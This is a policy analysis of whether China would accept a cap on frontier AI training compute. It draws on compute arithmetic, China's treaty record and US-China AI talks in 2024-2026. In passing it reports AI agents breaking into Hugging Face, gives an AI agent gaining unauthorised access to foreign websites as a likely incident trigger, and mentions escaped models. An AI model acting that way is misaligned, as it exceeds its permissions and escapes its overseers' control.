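Restrictions on research could help or hurt China. A general freeze on research into better training methods would be the worst version, because the leader's staff would still know its unpublished methods while China could no longer try to discover them. Beijing might prefer a narrower ban on letting AI systems design their successors, which would take away an advantage that the leader would probably gain first. However, Alibaba's Eddie Wu has described AI systems designing their successors as the road to superintelligence.

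Better algorithms would gradually weaken a cap on FLOP. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to get the same ability, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years will match a run nine times larger today. Whether this hurts the follower depends on who finds the improvements. Researchers find them by running experiments, and the leader has many more chips for that. Suppose the leader's methods become three times as efficient each year and the follower's only twice. When the follower reaches the cap after 1.4 years, the leader is still ahead by a factor of about 1.8 in effective compute, and the lead then grows by half every year. By 5.7 years from the start, it is back to ten. If the improvements spread quickly through papers, departing staff or the models themselves, the follower stays level once it reaches the cap.

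Export controls would slow everything that helps China catch up under a cap. The doubling column in the table gives some idea of the effect, and if Huawei's output stays near 1% of Nvidia's, China could find even doubling hard to sustain for long. A cap would be much less attractive to Beijing if the controls stayed in place. Washington would have less reason to keep them if nobody could train above the cap, though it might still want them for military reasons. Trade pressure could also enter the bargaining.

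### Reasons for Beijing to refuse anyway

The argument that China would benefit from a cap assumes that the limit would leave its companies room to catch up. Chinese officials would want to know whether a proposed limit was above or below the computing power their companies had already used, and might suspect that Washington would choose one below. If negotiators adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold from the Commerce Ministry's draft export rules as the ceiling, Chinese companies would reach it in about a year if their training compute grew fivefold annually. They would then remain fivefold behind a leader at 5 × 10^26. China has long refused to limit its nuclear weapons while its arsenal is smaller than others', and its officials would recognise the same problem here.

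Beijing may also expect to catch up without a treaty. China added more than eight times as much new generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, argues that energy will decide the contest because China can link many weaker chips and supply them with plenty of electricity. Qian disagrees. Although China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. She is probably right about the next few years, but the longer term is harder to predict. A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when it might be able to build the most advanced chipmaking machines and American data centres might be running short of power.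 Epoch forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's, but that forecast doesn't extend much beyond 2030.

China's interest in a treaty depends on what Xi and his advisers expect, and their refusal of H200 chips suggests they think Chinese chips will eventually be good enough. That expectation is a reason to reject a permanent cap, but not a temporary one. If China hoped to overtake the United States after 2030, it should welcome a cap that halted American progress until then and lapsed. Washington could work this out too, so the cap Beijing would like most is also one of the least likely to be offered.

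Inspection raises separate worries for Beijing. If Epoch's median estimate is about right, inspectors would find several hundred thousand smuggled chips in Chinese data centres, and could trace some of them back to the suppliers. They would also learn which institutions use them. Reuters found in procurement records that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on the American blacklist since 2001, had bought two H200s and signed five contracts to rent computing power (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*). Beijing would presumably want an amnesty before admitting inspectors.

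A published inventory could also embarrass a government whose companies say that the American restrictions have failed. A weaker power sometimes gains from keeping its rivals uncertain about its strength. But outsiders can already learn some of this information, as Cottier and Bye did when they estimated Horinger's computing power from commercial satellite photographs.

The shortage also gives Beijing more to fear from cheating than Washington has. At the same third of rated speed, Colossus 2 alone could finish a secret run ten times the size of a 5 × 10^26 cap in about 78 days. To finish the same run in 100 days, China would need about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is everything Huawei will make in 2026. An American company could therefore break the treaty with one data centre, while a Chinese company would have to take over nearly half the compute in the country, which would probably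 be noticed. A Chinese negotiator who understood this would want inspections of American data centres even more than an American would want inspections of Chinese ones. China's government dislikes inspection, but this gives it a reason to accept inspection if it were mutual.

Finally, Chinese officials already describe US chip controls as containment, or something close to it, and they might see a cap proposed by Americans the same way. Two days after the bureau announced its rule on remote access, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of having "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United States "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule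 curbing China's access to AI chips*). In the same report, Shanghai academic Chen Hong used the phrase "technological containment".

All of these statements except Chen's are official, but they are objections to a rule that binds only China, so they are little evidence of how China would respond to a rule that also bound Americans. They mostly affect trust. After four years in which each new rule made the chip controls tighter or more complicated, a Chinese official who argued that this particular American limit was good for China would be taking a personal risk.

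### What acceptance would look like

If China's leaders were persuaded by the argument for a cap, they would probably start by discussing specific numbers. A Chinese proposal for a ceiling in FLOP, especially one above the largest training run by a Chinese company, would be hard to explain unless somebody in Beijing had done this calculation. Rejecting a low cap while remaining open to a high one would be nearly as good evidence that they accepted the argument.

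Other signs would require more of Beijing. It could declare how many advanced chips its largest data centres hold, or accept inspectors at a few sites in exchange for access to American sites. It could also fund research on how to check the size of training runs, as scientists at the Venice meeting asked governments to do in 2024. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, would be a natural place for that research.

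Some developments would suggest that China's leadership did not want a cap. If Beijing suddenly let in every H200 chip it could get and put them into one national cluster for training, the most likely explanation would be that it had decided to race. That would also be the most likely explanation if officials demanded an end to export controls but showed no interest in limits on the United States, because a government that wanted a cap would care about both.

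In their prominent statements on AI safety from 2017 to 2026, Chinese officials have not presented a cap as a way for China to catch up. The scientists who signed the Beijing and Venice declarations based their case on the danger to everyone. Someone may still have made the catch-up argument in a little-noticed article or in the Party's internal papers.

Even people who believe this argument for a cap have good reason not to make it publicly. They would have to admit that China is behind and can't catch up soon by itself, which contradicts the official line on self-reliance. Liang Wenfeng's remark to investors that China was two years behind became public only through a leak. An official who thought the same would be more likely to write it in a classified memo than in the *People's Daily*, so the lack of a public statement is only weak evidence that officials don't believe the argument.

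## China's record in earlier agreements on dangerous technologies

Chinese officials have said very little in public about a cap on AI training, but since the 1960s Beijing has had to decide many times whether to accept limits on other dangerous technologies. Some of those decisions required China to give something up, so they are better evidence than speeches. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, claims that China has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties and complies strictly with them. The number is easy to confirm from the list at the back, but China's compliance varies from case to case.

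### Nuclear weapons and the test ban

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons and bars every other member from acquiring any. China was one of the five, but it denounced the treaty for two decades as a scheme to protect the superpowers' monopoly. It joined in March 1992, a few months before France.

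The terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were easy for China. Members with nuclear weapons do not have to accept inspections, though China volunteered some civilian sites. They promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. At first, China kept the first promise poorly. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, for a plant closed to international inspectors. After the United States threatened sanctions, China promised in May 1996 to stop helping such plants. China's arsenal has grown rather than shrunk in recent years, from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024, by Pentagon estimates.

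China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, on the day it opened in September 1996. The treaty is the closest precedent for a limit that preserves a rival's lead. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, and American laboratories had far better data and computers for maintaining their weapons without testing. China signed anyway, but only after finishing a series of tests on smaller warheads, the last of them eight weeks earlier.

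In the negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China pushed to make on-site inspections hard to trigger. Its negotiators also distrusted evidence from national intelligence agencies, and they had recent reason to. In 1993 the United States had insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search in a Saudi port found none. Under the final text, an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

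Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate voted down in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until both of them and seven other countries ratify it. China has agreed to build 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory for the treaty's detection network, and has been its second-largest funder since 2020, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). But *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, cites a 2020 US complaint that China had blocked access to data from its sensors.

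### The alleged test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and of preparing larger tests (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). DiNanno said the Chinese army had muffled the blast by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later cited a seismic station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, that recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw saw very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. The Chinese embassy called the allegation "entirely unfounded" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*).

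Independent evidence has not settled whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs the detection network, confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart but could not tell what caused them. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and American officials put the alleged test at 10 tons. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* compared photographs taken before and after the date and found it hard to verify whether a test took place. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the State Department's compliance report of April 2025, nearly five years after the alleged test, did not mention one.

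If the accusation is true, China broke a commitment where it thought nobody could catch it, and observers should expect it to break any AI limit that inspectors can't measure. The test would be much weaker evidence that China would risk a large violation, because it was allegedly about a fiftieth of the size the network can identify.

The United States is helping to keep the treaty out of force, which prevents inspectors from visiting the site to check its accusation. The two governments have discussed the matter quietly. CNN reported in October 2026 that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, which would have been a sign of commitment that is hard to fake. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that senior Chinese officials denied this to the journal.

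### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that Beijing will let foreigners inspect its industry. China signed it in January 1993 and ratified it before it came into force in 1997. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and allow inspections of civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set tonnages. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian factories, more than any other member. That is about 25 a year, compared with the 18 a year allowed to each side under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons.

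The inspections are less intrusive than the total suggests. Inspectors announce routine visits in advance, and no member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice search of a suspected site. Some of the other 193 visits concerned munitions that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War, which Beijing is keen for outsiders to see. The State Department says it cannot certify that China fully complies, citing Chinese military research on drugs that could incapacitate people. China gave up weapons of little use to it and gained secure access to trade in chemicals that the convention restricts for non-members.

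China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, nine years after it came into force. The treaty bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, and the Chinese white paper supports negotiating a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". China gives up little by supporting one as long as the United States objects. American officials believe China ran an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, which would mean it broke the treaty after joining. China denies ever having had one, and without inspections nobody can prove either side right.

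### The CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India at first refused to join, even though the protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and poor ones would have to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the protocol's members added a fund to cover the cost of switching, which persuaded China to join in June 1991. With the fund's help, China closed its main CFC factories in July 2007, two and a half years early.

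In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Reported production was close to zero, so someone was making it illegally. A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already contacted Chinese foam makers, many of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

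Chinese officials inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, but said they had found too little illegal production to explain the rise. Atmospheric scientists led by Sunyoung Park reported in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had fallen back to roughly their earlier level by 2019.

The central government had little reason to want the illegal production, so China appears to have signed in good faith but failed to control its companies. Outsiders detected the violation without China's permission because the gas drifted over their instruments, and the cheating largely stopped after they published their findings. But the factories had been producing the gas for several years before anyone noticed.

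### Refusing to negotiate over warheads

China has refused every American proposal for three-way nuclear reductions with Russia. In 2020 its chief arms control official, Fu Cong, said that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The Foreign Ministry wrote in April 2026 that asking China to join such talks at this stage was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic", because its arsenal was far smaller than the other two. The United States and Russia each have around 4,000 warheads in their military stockpiles.

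China agreed to bilateral talks with the United States on nuclear arms control, and officials met in Washington in November 2023. Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A continuing AI agreement could also be vulnerable to disputes over unrelated issues.

Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits, and Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), considers it weaker on disarmament than one the same countries signed in 2022. But Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

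That morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building weapons if the United States got rid of 2,000. If he described the exchange accurately, Beijing's condition fell well short of parity, because the American stockpile would still be more than twice the size of China's. Trump's account is the only evidence of the offer.

China might more readily accept a limit set above its present level. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China all observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would probably not exceed even if it loaded every launcher it has. A cap on AI training set above China's largest run would work the same way.

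Checking compliance with such a ceiling would be harder. Beijing treats nuclear transparency as voluntary and says openness about intentions matters most, so it publishes its nuclear policy but keeps the number of its warheads secret. If officials came to regard a data centre's chips as military, they could use that principle to justify secrecy about them more easily than about a chemical factory's tanks.

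### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. It had no inspectors or penalties, but the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking the previous year and had threatened sanctions before Xi's visit.

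In September 2015, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests, and counted more than 60 intrusions a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. The fall began about a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have caused all of it. Xi was reorganising the army and punishing corruption at the time, and some hackers probably became more careful. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of violating the agreement, and prosecutors charged two men with stealing from technology companies on behalf of the Ministry of State Security.

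This case counts against China on compliance. Beijing accepted an awkward limit under pressure, seems to have observed it at least partly for a year or two, and let it lapse as relations worsened over trade. The case also shows the risk of promises that depend on guessing a hacker's purpose, since the same break-in could be legitimate espionage or forbidden theft.

### A narrow ban on autonomous weapons

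In April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would have covered almost none that a military would want. To count, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human involvement throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations.

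China has stuck to general principles on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it abstained when the UN General Assembly voted to study them, while the United States voted in favour. In a white paper, the Chinese government called for all such weapons to stay under human control. Xi and Biden similarly agreed in 2024 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If negotiators let Beijing define "superintelligence" as it has defined autonomous weapons, as a system that nobody could stop, China could sign a ban while its companies kept building everything short of that.

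### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalties. The authorities stopped his work within days, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo has faced up to seven years in prison.

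China banned gene-edited babies domestically without a treaty or any foreign concession. It did so only after a scandal, which fits the habit of waiting for harm that Angela Zhang finds in the five-year plan. China also gave up little, because no industry depended on edited babies and laboratories could go on editing embryos for research. Profitable AI research cannot be separated from work on superintelligence in the same way.

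### Does China join equal treaties and resist inspection?

China is often said to join universal agreements that bind its rivals equally and to resist those that lock it into an inferior position or allow foreign inspections. The table compares this claim with the international cases.

| Case | Same rules for China's rivals? | Outside checks | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes for the five nuclear powers, not for others | Only at sites China volunteers | Joined after 24 years |
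| Test ban | Yes, but it preserved an American lead | Sensors now, visits after entry into force | Signed, never ratified |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Regular visits, including to factories | Joined from the start |
| Biological weapons | Yes | None | Joined after nine years |
| Ozone | Easier for developing countries | Scientists measure the air | Joined once the fund existed |
| Three-way warhead cuts | Terms never negotiated | Probably inspections | Refused |
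| Commercial hacking | Yes | None | Agreed under threat of sanctions |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | None proposed | Backed a ban that restricts little |

China's refusal to negotiate over warheads best fits the view that it rejects unequal agreements. Its acceptance of the test ban does not fit, because the ban froze testing while China was far behind, and neither does its acceptance of chemical weapons inspections. China also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which openly discriminates between states, but China is in the favoured group. Beijing therefore seems to object to being ranked below others rather than to inequality in general.

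The record fits somewhat better with a looser rule that China accepts a limit when it already has what it needs, when the limit requires it to give up little, or when someone pays it to comply. China also accepts foreign inspectors in its chemical factories more readily than near its nuclear warheads. But eight cases are few, and it is easy to make up a rule afterwards that fits them.

China is most eager for limits on technologies in which the United States leads. In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space, which they revised in 2014. The draft did not provide for inspections and would not have banned missiles fired at satellites from the ground, such as the one China tested in 2007. Chinese writers suspect that the United States also seeks limits that favor itself. In a Global Times essay, the director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University accepted "reciprocal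 constraints" on AI but warned that talk of arms control could "entrench existing technological disparities" in international rules.

The record suggests that Beijing could accept a cap on AI that leaves it room to grow and would probably reject one that froze it at its current level. The test ban is the main reason to doubt that it would reject a freeze, because it shows that China will sometimes accept a lasting disadvantage if it first gets time to finish what matters most to it.

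### The American and Soviet records

China's behaviour looks less unusual when compared with that of the other nuclear powers. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for decades before accepting intrusive ones in 1987, and it agreed to limit its long-range missiles only when it had roughly caught up with the United States, around 1970. It also committed the worst known violation of any of these treaties, a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people after the Soviet Union had signed the ban. Britain and France, which have small arsenals, are as reluctant as China to join nuclear reductions.

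The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. It finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline, and US law allows the president to refuse a chemical inspection on national security grounds. In 2020, the year of the alleged Chinese explosion, American officials were debating whether to resume nuclear testing, according to Deep Cuts (2026), a group of arms control specialists. New START expired in February 2026 after Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to its limits for another year.

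None of this excuses a Chinese violation. But Washington and Moscow also refused to negotiate from weakness, and their compliance was also in doubt, yet their treaties cut the two largest nuclear arsenals by most of their warheads. Those treaties worked because each side could check the other, so China's record is a reason to insist on checks in an agreement rather than give up on one.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

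AI models, unlike nuclear warheads, have civilian customers. The War on the Rocks article on hotlines argues that this makes cheating hard to detect and governments unwilling to disclose what their systems can do. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution, because it regulates a huge commercial industry by purpose and quantity. But its inspectors look for particular substances that most factories have no reason to make. The Montreal Protocol on ozone was easier still, because companies could sell substitutes for CFCs.

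Governments also have no agreed unit for measuring AI. Even to count warheads, negotiators needed an arbitrary rule. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. A rule like that can last when the weapons change slowly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added to its list of the most dangerous chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it came into force. Negotiators would have to revise a cap on computing power far more often, because better training methods let developers build more capable systems with the same computing power.

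The largest difference between these agreements and a ban on superintelligence is how much one violation matters. The illegal foam factories did limited damage, and the ozone layer is still recovering. Ten extra tons of explosive yield at Lop Nur would not have changed the nuclear balance. A ban on superintelligence might fail if a violation lasted as long as the foam makers' did. A record of mostly keeping agreements, with some minor cheating and a correction after exposure, would be good enough for most treaties but might not be for this one.

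## How Beijing responded to slowdown proposals and AI talks, 2024 to 2026

The most direct evidence in the record on the compliance objection is how Chinese officials have responded on AI itself. China's conduct over warheads, hacking and foam-making gas is only indirect evidence. Since 2024, Chinese officials have discussed AI with American officials in Geneva and at a series of summits. In June and September 2026, they also had to respond when an American company urged developers everywhere to slow down.

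### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation said it had protested against American restrictions. Diplomats and security officials led both delegations, so neither government seems to have expected much technical work. The two sides held no second round while Biden was president.

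The most concrete result of that period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China took six months to agree, although the pledge did not require it to give up anything it was known to want. In September 2024 it had declined to endorse a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, which about 60 countries backed at a conference in Seoul. The blueprint covered far more than nuclear weapons, so the two decisions are compatible, but they suggest that Beijing will agree to some things with Washington that it is reluctant to accept in a larger group convened by American allies.

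AI nearly disappeared from US-China talks at first under Trump. When he met Xi in October 2025, Xi named AI as one possible area for cooperation, alongside telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to Fortune (2025). The two leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that neither government's account mentioned competition over technology. Four months later, the two sides agreed on eight outcomes, one of which was AI. Between May and that agreement, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Xi told the Shanghai conference that governments must prevent loss of control.

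### Two calls to slow down

Anthropic made the first call on 4 June 2026, asking the leading laboratories worldwide to slow down or pause for a time. Its report warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Some Chinese commentators questioned the company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

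The commentator Chen Jing (陈经) made the same point on the *Global Times* website in *AI巨头喊“刹车”,小心被算计* ("When AI giants call for the brakes, beware of a trap"). He also attacked the argument itself, writing that self-improving AI was still speculation because people continue to design the systems, set the goals and check the results. He called the fear that AI threatens human survival absurd.

Chen's article is weak evidence of policy, but neither of his objections concerns chips. A reader who agreed with him would see no reason to accept a limit even if Washington lifted every export control. In November, *Qiushi*, a far more authoritative outlet, took the opposite view of the danger.

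On 5 June, the day after Anthropic's report, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation" (China Daily, 2026). She then listed China's own proposals for governing AI, but did not discuss the danger.

Amodei's essay of 12 September was harder to answer in this way because it dealt with China directly. According to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026), he wrote that slowing development worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve its edge. By the report's account, he did not ask for new restrictions.

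From Beijing's perspective, both countries would slow down under this proposal while the United States kept its lead and the controls that hold China back. Those controls would also slow China's efforts to catch up under a cap.

The essay also came at a bad moment, days after the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. China's Commerce Ministry had replied that Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The *Global Times* published its "Cold War playbook" editorial on 13 September, describing the essay as a veiled call to contain China.

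### What the Foreign Ministry said about slowing down

The ministry responded a day after the newspaper did. By then Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also called for slower development, and Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents the ministry's remarks as a response to all three men. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance and served no one's interest, and that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development".

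In Xinhua's account, Guo neither rejected nor supported a slowdown. He objected to the essay's tone, then moved on to general principles, much as Mao had done in June. Xinhua may have shortened his answer, but a state news agency would be very unlikely to leave out a new official position on a question it had just described.

Both of Guo's phrases are ambiguous. "Vicious competition" is close to the "reckless competition" that Ding Xuexiang warned about at Davos, and a government worried about a race might want everyone to slow down. "Open and inclusive development" sounds more like the language of a government that wants to keep building AI. Neither idea was new, so Guo was probably repeating approved language because he had no instructions to say more.

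His evasion is slight evidence against David Sacks's claim that China has already rejected slowing down, because Trump had dismissed the idea the day before and China could have done the same without much blame. The *Global Times* editorial comes closer to a rejection, but it was mostly about containment.

Even a flat rejection of Amodei's proposal would have been weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a binding cap. Suppose again that an observer puts the chance that Beijing is willing at 30%. A willing government would probably still reject a slowdown that came with chip controls, say 90% of the time, and an unwilling one 95% of the time. A rejection would then lower the observer's estimate only from 30% to about 29%.

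### The two texts from Washington

The state-linked social media account that had demanded proof of safety rules for American companies also called for disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump announced no such rules before the summit, but the talks went ahead. The account may not have been speaking for the negotiators, or Beijing may not regard the talks as substantive.

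On 20 September vice-premier He Lifeng met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York for trade talks, and American officials proposed a dialogue that would include a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the subject in a single sentence at the end of its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two countries' leaders approved the proposed dialogue within a week.

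Each government then published its own account. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces its wording on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released a list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), whose contents appear in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The table also includes Xi's remarks at the White House, as Chinese officials reported them.

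| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A two-way communication channel | The same |
| Preventing misuse | Not in the passage on the dialogue | The two countries should do this together |
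| Human control | Not in the passage on the dialogue | AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Technology restrictions | Not in the passage on the dialogue | The two countries should not "guard against" each other |

The two governments describe the commitments almost identically, so their officials presumably agreed on the wording. Both also refer to the "next" meeting, which suggests they count the conversation in New York as the first.

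The two governments differ on what to call the technology. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, and Chinese texts still use "AI". Because the White House now uses the term for all AI, the name of the dialogue is no evidence that either side wants to discuss systems far more capable than people.

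The points that appear only in China's account of the summit all came from Xi. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit* reports him saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, which is probably a complaint about export controls. His line about human control repeats what he had said in Shanghai, and the Americans did not have to agree to it.

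Both accounts promise a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The foreign minister, Wang Yi, later explained that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was talking about relations in general, but if Beijing applied the same standard to AI, it would object to any slowdown whose stated purpose was to preserve an American lead. Preserving that lead was one stated purpose of Amodei's proposal.

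Neither leader sounded ready after the summit to restrain his own companies. Trump said shortly afterward that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi made no comparable remark in the Chinese accounts, but he did not propose a slowdown either.

### What the incident channel would need

Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report under the agreement or what a notification would contain. Seven weeks later, the governments had still not said who would staff the notification channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

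Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, what the two governments would need to do to report AI incidents to each other. Each would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when an incident was bad enough to tell the other side, and both would need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo said a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

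China could find it harder than it looks to share reports of dangerous AI failures, because a company that reported an escaped model would reveal a weakness to its own government and then to a rival one. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect such information. But if the Chinese government made its laboratories report dangerous failures, it would learn things about their unreleased models that its present filing system misses. Officials would need that knowledge to enforce a limit later.

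War on the Rocks emphasises that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification, and compares them with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Washington and Beijing have a reason to want these measures that is unrelated to superintelligence. According to the article, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between them in spring 2026.

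The Cold War hotline was useful, and American presidents used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, but agreeing to a hotline is a poor predictor of agreeing to limits. Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in June 1963 and banned all nuclear tests except underground ones that August, but they had already been negotiating over tests for years. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The closest Chinese precedent is less encouraging, because China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US air force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

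### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the next summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have gone a little beyond the September agreement. It would also have been a useful start towards limits on what AI systems can do, because two governments planning such limits would need to agree on tests.

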